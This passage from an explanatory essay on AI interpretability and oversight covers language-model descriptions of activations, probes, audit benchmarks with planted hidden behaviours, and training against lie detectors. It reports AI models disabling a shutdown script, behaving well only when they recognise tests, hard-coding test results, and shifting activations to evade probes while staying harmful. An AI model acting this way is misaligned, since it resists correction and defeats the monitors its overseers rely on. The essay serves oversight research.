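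The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. But editing leaves traces, and a judge can sometimes spot the original sentence without any evidence. Denamganaï therefore ran every line-up again with a description from a different conversation, and used the result as a control baseline:

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one. This gain of 0.052 is 12% of the 0.437 between the wrong-description score and a perfect score of 1. By the same measure, the gain was about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, and between 92% and 100% for a judge that read the transcript.

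The descriptions did much better when the false accounts came from other conversations, with the judge scoring 0.857 for Qwen, a gain of 73%. So the descriptions usually contained enough to identify the conversation, but not enough to determine its details. The judge did use the descriptions. When Denamganaï added a nonsense word to both the true account and the description, the judge matched them nearly every time.

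Part of this gap was unavoidable. The activation is computed from the transcript, and the description from the activation. If Y is whether an account of the conversation is true, and I measures how much information one thing carries about another, then

I(Y; description) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; transcript)

If the transcript settles a fact, the description can't add any information about it, and one activation may have lost most of the details before the NLA reads it. A linear probe on the activation gained only 17%, which fell to about 5%, not statistically distinguishable from zero, when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts. The line-ups therefore don't show that the verbaliser failed to report details it had, but they do show that an overseer can't rely on a description from one activation to settle such details.

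Private codes weren't the main reason. Denamganaï also used the reconstructors as judges. Each one rebuilt an activation from the description and from each account, and Denamganaï checked which account's activation was most similar to the description's. Gemma's reconstructor matched Qwen's descriptions to accounts about as well as Qwen's own did. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 percentage points better than Qwen's when the true accounts kept their original wording, so Gemma's describer and reconstructor may share some private conventions. But the descriptions from both NLAs were of little use for separating true accounts from false ones.

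An activation oracle did no better than the NLA. The judge gained 19% when given the oracle's answers instead of the NLA's descriptions of Gemma. This was a limited test of oracles, because Denamganaï asked only for a description of the text. Questions about the accounts in the line-up would have been closer to what oracles learn to do.

### Did the hint cause the answer?

Because people can read a transcript without an NLA, Denamganaï ran a second test about something that can't be determined from the transcript. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Some prompts included a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured answer D.

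Suppose the model answers B without a hint and D when a hint recommends D. The hint caused the change. For comparison, Denamganaï asked the same question with the hint moved to B, the model's own answer, and the model usually kept B. In both transcripts, the model sees a hint and then gives the letter it recommended. Only the run without the hint shows which answer the hint caused, and no judge saw that run. That run provides a known answer about the model's processing, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says people usually lack.

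The judge had to choose between an account in which the hint caused the answer and one in which it made no difference. A judge that knew the subject could guess the cause without learning anything about the model, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the model's own answers were often right. Guessing this way alone scored 0.82 on one of the two sets of questions. Denamganaï therefore also reported results for cases in which every hint pointed to a wrong option.

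A judge that read the descriptions gained no more than 8% in any version of the test. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Yet the activations contained the information. A linear probe trained to separate the two kinds of case reached AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on the two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma.

The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of this one distinction, while the NLA had to select what to include. Denamganaï also chose the position in the text where the probe worked best, and the NLA might have mentioned the hint at another position. But an overseer who doesn't know what to look for also has to work out what matters, and NLAs are supposed to help with that. The result also fits the fact that reconstruction favours whatever accounts for the most variance, since a hint's influence may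 account for very little.

### Reading for themes and checking the rest

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who built NLAs, don't recommend trusting single claims. They advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming anything important by another method. Their analysis supports the first two recommendations. Themes were right more than twice as often as details, and when they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true.

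Repetition helps most against random errors. A systematic error will also recur, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbaliser describes them all. For example, an NLA that had swapped "help" and "deceive" would make the same mistake at every token.

Confirmation by another method is much stronger evidence. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to add some numbers using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491, the correct answer, and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account. It showed features for a number ending in 91 before the tool ran, and these outweighed the features for the tool's answer. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer.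 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Claude had noticed the discrepancy, and they didn't conclude that it had planned to deceive anyone.

It is harder to confirm that a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted it as showing awareness if any of the descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in its own words. The rate was lower in real conversations. It rose when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards a direction for "this is a test" and fell when they pushed the other way. It also tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

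These results show that the NLA responds to something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that what it responds to need not be a belief. An activation that recorded only that a prompt looked artificial, or had the format of a benchmark, would change in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rate also doesn't measure how strongly Claude suspects a test. The rate depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, and in one evaluation it was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned being tested.

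Šekrst and Geld conclude that descriptions of a model's activations are hardest to confirm where overseers most need confirmation. Researchers can check a claim about arithmetic or faulty training data, but they know the truth about a hidden goal only in models they built to have one. Psychologists have sometimes been able to check people's explanations of their own choices. In one experiment, researchers secretly swapped the photograph of a face that a participant had just chosen for the one the participant had rejected. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers could tell that these reasons were wrong because they had a record of the original choice, but nobody has such a record for a production model's goals.

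This is too pessimistic about interventions, which don't require anyone to know the truth in advance. Šekrst and Geld suggest that an overseer edit only the part of a description that characterises the activation, then pass both versions through the reconstructor. If the result doesn't change, the score is no evidence for that part, and the overseer should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the overseer can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the description implies. They would also like NLAs to list identifying and characterising claims separately, and to report how often the checkable claims are false.

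Steering, as in the rhyme experiment, could work even if the verbaliser had only guessed what the activation contained. Denamganaï proposes instead that researchers change the model's internal state while leaving the transcript alone, check from the model's later behaviour that the change worked, and then see whether the description changes to match. The transcript would be the same with or without the change, so a reader that relied only on the text could do no better than chance. The test would show whether the NLA can report a state of that kind, though a state that researchers create may differ from one that arises in ordinary training.

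### Training the target to be easier to read

Dingeto takes a different approach and trains the target model so that chosen facts are easy to find in its activations. During training, small linear predictors read one layer and try to recover these facts. The loss becomes

total loss = ordinary prediction loss + w × loss of the linear predictors

The weight w sets how much this term counts relative to the text-prediction term. Training adjusts the target's own weights to reduce both terms, so the target learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto then discards the predictors and tests the target with new probes, in case the target and the original predictors have developed a code that other probes can't read.

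In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had occurred in the recent text. New probes recovered these facts with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, up from 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training. The ordinary prediction loss rose by 0.010, which wasn't distinguishable from zero. When an NLA was trained on this model, 44% of the words it named were in the text, compared with 6% for an NLA trained on the unmodified model.

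The probes were more useful for catching these errors. Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the word that keeps the reconstruction score as high as possible. The attacker could hide about 87% of the drop in score that the false word would otherwise have caused. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, whereas a probe on the unmodified model was at chance. The attacker could edit only the text, not the activation that the probe read.

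The benefit didn't extend to words outside the chosen set, and it faded within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stayed in place. The method also controls what the activation stores without ensuring that the model uses it. When Dingeto changed the activation at that layer, the model's behaviour hardly changed, so a model could store accurate information there for the probe to read while relying on other parts of the network to produce its output.

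It also needs correct labels for every fact it makes readable. These are easy to get when the fact is whether a word occurred in a passage. Labels for whether a model intends to deceive someone would have to come from people's judgments of the model's behaviour. Training on those judgments would make people's beliefs about the model easy to read, whether or not they matched the information represented in the model.

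## When is accurate prediction enough for oversight?

How well a predictor must work, and whether it must also explain anything, depends on the task. An overseer may want to rank cases for people to review, raise an alarm, find the cause of a fault, repair it, or judge whether a model will be safe in untested conditions. For example, a description that gets the theme of an activation right and the details wrong is poor evidence for any single claim, but it may still help an overseer decide which of a thousand transcripts to read first.

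### What each task requires

Accurate prediction is enough for ranking transcripts for people to read. Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain deception and people have time to read 100. If they choose at random, they will find 0.2 deceptive transcripts on average. If a probe ranks half of the deceptive ones in its top 100, they will find 10. This works whether or not the model uses what the probe detects. The probe can also rely on a confound, as long as the confound continues to occur with deception. The main danger is that nobody reads the transcripts with low scores, so deception that the probe misses goes unnoticed. Reading a small random sample as well reduces this danger, also without requiring an explanation.

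An alarm also needs only prediction, but the predictions have to be better because the system acts on each one. In particular, the false-positive rate has to be low on the data the system will be used on. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect lies in conversations where an assistant has sensitive information to hide. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, the probes wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of truthful responses for all but the smallest models. When the researchers trained the probes on a different collection of lies, the rate for Alibaba's Qwen models rose above 30%. They might have predicted this failure from an explanation of what the probes had learned, but they found it without one, by measuring the error rate on the new data.

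To find the cause of a fault, an overseer has to show that changing something would have changed the behaviour. A predictor can't show this by itself, because a signal can predict a behaviour without causing it, but it can suggest what to change. The cause may also lie outside the network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it couldn't reconcile this instruction with the one to solve the problems. When they added to the prompt that allowing shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

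That experiment identifies a cause in the wording of the instructions, which may be all that a developer needs. It doesn't show how the network weighs one instruction against another. If Gemini had complied only because the new wording looked like a test, the result would have been the same.

Repairing a fault without causing others requires some causal knowledge, though it can be shallow. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This partly repaired the tests without explaining how Claude recognises them. Repairing the model would be harder, because a change that suppresses bad behaviour in the test cases may leave the cause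 in place.

Predictive success is weakest as evidence that a model will be safe in new conditions. Past accuracy supports a forecast only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the model's behavior, and these are hard to identify without some idea of how the model works.

### One disagreement in 10,000

Suppose two accounts of a model fit everything an overseer has seen. According to the "reliable" account, the model always follows its safety rules. According to the "trigger" account, it breaks them whenever a request has a certain feature, found in 1 of every 10,000 requests. The accounts agree about all other requests. The chance that n random tests include no request with the feature is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, or 37% for 10,000 tests. In that case, the results would fit both accounts and give the overseer no reason to prefer either. Yet if the model then handled a million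 requests, about 100 of them would have the feature.

More random tests help when the feature is no rarer than this. About 30,000 tests reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, and 46,000 reduce it to 1%. But a feature that occurred in 1 request out of 10 million would still appear about 100 times in a billion uses, and the overseer would need 30 million tests to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

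The overseer can ignore the difference between the accounts if the model gives clumsy answers in those 100 cases, but 100 is far too many if the model gives instructions for making a nerve agent.

Chosen tests can be much more efficient. If the overseer can specify the trigger exactly, one request containing it is enough to distinguish the accounts, assuming the model responds consistently. A vaguer suspicion also helps. Suppose the overseer thinks the trigger occurs only in requests about network security, which make up 1 request in 200. If that is right, 1 in 50 of these requests contains the trigger, and testing 200 of them leaves a 2% chance of missing it. An explanation can therefore be useful even before anyone has confirmed it, because it suggests which requests to test.

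Interventions can help test the trigger account when nobody can find a triggering request. The account might imply that a particular pattern of activity switches off the model's refusals. Researchers could create this pattern while the model processes an ordinary harmful request, much as they made Claude name the capital of California by changing its "Texas" features. If the model still refuses, that is evidence against the account.

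Neither method works if nobody has thought of the trigger account. The trigger may also be impossible to find by search. If it is a password of 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. Or the trigger could be a condition that testers can't reproduce, such as the model having good evidence that nobody is watching.

Interventions also have limits. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay about what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, reports that fully understanding a network's circuits can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even a network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets that researchers could silence. This is the worst case, and real networks may be easier to understand. The essay adds that interventions can produce "localization illusions", in which researchers wrongly tie a function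 to one part of a network.

### Audits with imperfect tools

A tool that is often wrong can still help an auditor who checks its suggestions. To measure how much, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

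The auditor was an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of audited model and tool.

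The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, the control baseline. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write the openings of many texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Two similar tools scored 53.2% and 51.6%, and none of the three reads activations.

Tools that read or change activations helped less. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. It barely changed on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered success by about 4 percentage points. With the tool that pushed activations towards honesty, the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs overall, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and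 the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

Some individual cases were more encouraging. On the easiest version of one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the tools that don't read activations did slightly better, with 15 of 16. The autoencoder surfaced features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. The agent didn't need to know whether those features caused the bias, because it could check the lead by questioning the model.

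Useful evidence from a tool doesn't help if the agent can't follow it up. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". In one case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

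These success rates would probably be lower in a real audit. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an agent would wrongly flag a normal model. An agent with ten guesses also doesn't have to identify which one is right.

Anthropic's test of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) posed a harder problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. It had 47 odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find their common cause. Its report had to go beyond listing habits and show that the model had knowledge of these flaws as a documented phenomenon. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using rules that two of the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports.

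Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. If each run has a 12% chance of success, 20 independent runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Repeated runs are therefore useful to an overseer who can recognise the right answer, for instance by testing whether it predicts further habits, but an overseer who had to trust a single report would usually be wrong.

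It matters little to an auditor whether the verbaliser got the invented study of reward models from the activations or from its own weights, because the lead is correct either way. The source would matter if overseers took the same description as proof of what the model was thinking.

The NLA mainly helped agents connect the odd habits to one cause. Agents with an NLA didn't find significantly more of the habits. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, they did well by searching and the NLA added nothing.

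### More training, worse audits

Bazzani and Mossing used several auditing tasks to test whether more accurate reconstruction makes NLAs more useful. In one, they gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then had to infer this from an NLA's description of the activation at the last square. The test included 438 mistakes that the square had caused and 438 that it hadn't, matched for difficulty.

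The researchers followed 12 training runs, three for each of four NLA designs. After the first 100 rounds, the descriptions became less informative about mathematics problems and old books. Over the remaining 400 rounds, the NLAs got better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected, but no better at detecting the influence of the square.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information might be missing from a description. The activations may not contain it. They may contain it, but it may contribute too little to reconstruction for training to reward it. Or training may reward it, but the NLA may not have learned to include it yet. Longer training could help only with the last. For the influence of the square, they favour the first reason, that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite Karvonen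 and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several similar methods did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

They also tried rewarding descriptions directly for being true. A language model checked each description against the text, adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. Fifty rounds of this at the end of training made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. But when the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague, which made its descriptions less useful to an auditor. For instance, it described an "academic event or presentation announcement" where the ordinary NLA described a Korean language club and named a university.

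### When the score becomes a training target

The same thing can happen to the model that people oversee. A developer with a good lie detector might train a model until the detector stops finding lies. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) relates this danger to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. For example, two units might both signal a coming lie when the lie depends on only one of them. If the probe reads the other unit, training can suppress that unit and leave the lie unchanged.

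*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested when this happens. The researchers took two small language models that complied with harmful requests and let them write answers. At each token, they calculated

probe loss = max(0, 1 + z)

Here z is the probe's score, which is positive when the probe classifies the activation as harmful. A score of 0.5 gives a loss of 1.5, and the loss reaches zero when the score falls to −1. Training changed the model to reduce this loss, while a second term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

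When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the loss fell to zero but the models stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The models had learned to move their activations across the probe's boundary without changing their behaviour. When the researchers instead updated the probe after every step, using the model's current activations, harmfulness fell sharply. Updating the probe seems to have made evasion harder than changing the behaviour. The method also raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score, on a test of whether it contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure, from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

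The researchers then trained new probes on the finished models. These detected dishonesty about as well as before training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 compared with 0.99. This is encouraging evidence that the models still distinguish honest text from dishonest text. It is weaker evidence that a new probe would catch the lies they still tell, because the main test used examples from the same source as the probes' training data.

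The harmless models also behaved strangely. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, saying that a "bomb" is a delicious dish. Many other answers were garbled. The probe's score penalised harmful activations but didn't specify what a good answer would be, just as the points in the boat race didn't require the boat to go around the track.

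Hollinsworth and colleagues used their lie detector less directly. A developer shows labellers a truthful answer and a lie, and trains a reward model on their preferences. In this simulation, an expensive labeller who usually recognises lies checks whatever the detector flags, and a cheap one who likes convincing lies judges the rest. The chance that the lie wins is

1 / (1 + e^(value of truth − value of lie))

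The truth has a value of 1, a lie that the detector misses has a value of 2, and a lie that it catches has a value of −1. The lie is therefore preferred to the truth 73% of the time when the detector misses it and 12% of the time when the detector catches it. If the detector catches 90% of lies, the lie is preferred only about 18% of the time overall. But a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of lie will still favour the kind the detector misses, and the model being trained can learn to tell those lies.

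The detector therefore has to be very good. In an earlier study of the method, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), models lied much more often when the detector caught a smaller share of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, with a detector that catches 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from a model with 1 billion weights and 14% from one with 405 billion. The trend is good news, since larger models might have been better at exploiting the detector's weaknesses. But 14% is still a lot of undetected lying, and the researchers ran few experiments at the largest size.

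Reward models are also underdetermined. *Features as Rewards* (2026) notes that a flexible reward model can learn many rules that all fit a limited set of judgments. Training then pushes the target towards whatever the learned rule rewards, including in cases the judgments never covered.

A developer can keep one probe out of training and use it only to check the result, but this works only once. Suppose 10 of 100 trained versions of a model are deceptive and the probe catches 9 of them with no false alarms. If the developer discards those 9, only 1 of the remaining 91 versions is deceptive, but the probe couldn't catch that one, so running it again would reveal nothing. Discarding models that fail a test therefore has the same effect as training against the test, though more slowly.

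### Usefulness or explanation?

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why the team now prefers work that it can test on today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress towards safer AI, and then try the simplest methods first.

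The team learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it spent months reducing the autoencoders' error in reconstructing activations, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. The researchers learned more by applying autoencoders to particular tasks. For example, they expected a probe that used a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. They still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

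Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the aim of mechanistic interpretability is explanation. They compare a network treated purely as a predictor to an oracle. One can believe an oracle because it has been right before, but its answers contain no reasons to examine. They argue that a network's own computations can supply such reasons, because a network that succeeds on new data must have captured some regularity in the world, and a regularity can be described more briefly than a list of cases, as an equation describes the swing of a pendulum. They admit that people may not be able to understand what the network has learned. They call the conjecture that people can the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true.

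A record of accurate predictions is a good reason to rely on a predictor for ranking and alarms, so there is little need for an explanation in those uses. Explanation matters much more for judging safety in new conditions, because the predictor may not stay accurate there.

The two positions overlap because both connect explanation to prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be falsifiable, so explanations have to make predictions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows a proxy task to consist of testing a prediction from an explanation. An essay in The Transmitter describes a view from statistics and machine learning that links the two more closely, by treating a causal explanation as a prediction that stays true under interventions. A barometer's forecast fails that test because forcing the needle down doesn't bring a storm. The essay adds that stable prediction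 isn't enough to reveal a mechanism, because researchers also have to measure and change its parts.

The remaining disagreement is about strategy. One commenter on the DeepMind post objects that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have planned their work around its eventual uses. The team agrees that curiosity should guide part of the field but thinks too many researchers already prefer to work that way.

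The evidence from autoencoders supports the team's insistence on testing. The team learned little about sparse autoencoders from reconstruction error, and better reconstruction sometimes made NLAs worse for auditing. But a score on a poorly chosen task can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. Safety in untested conditions is the hardest goal to turn into a task, because researchers can't run the test in advance.

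### Where the comparison with brains fails

Most of the differences between brains and AI systems make AI systems easier to explain. Researchers can read and change every weight and activation in a network. They can also copy the network and try many changes from the same starting point, whereas a neuroscientist who damages part of a monkey's brain can't restore it and try another part. Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor finds it, as AuditBench does, and they can search the training data for the source of a behaviour. Neuroscientists have no comparable way to give an animal a known mechanism or to read the full history of what it has learned.

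Perfect access to a network doesn't guarantee understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who can measure and move every atom but still can't explain how the weather works. Perfect access does make it easy to test an explanation once somebody has proposed one.

Overseeing an AI system is harder than predicting a brain because the system's training can change in response to the overseer. Neurons in a monkey's V4 don't change their responses to affect a model's Brain-Score, so a model that predicts them well this year should still do so next year if the animal and the images are similar. Developers constantly change AI systems, partly in response to what their monitoring tools report. The experiment with the unchanging probe shows that a tool that worked before such training may fail afterwards, even if its score looks perfect.

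Psychologists face a version of this problem, because people also change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. But an AI system can learn about its examiners from its training text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had not learned about the paper that introduced the auditing game. A future target model could easily have been trained on text about the probes, planted behaviours and tests that researchers plan to use on it.
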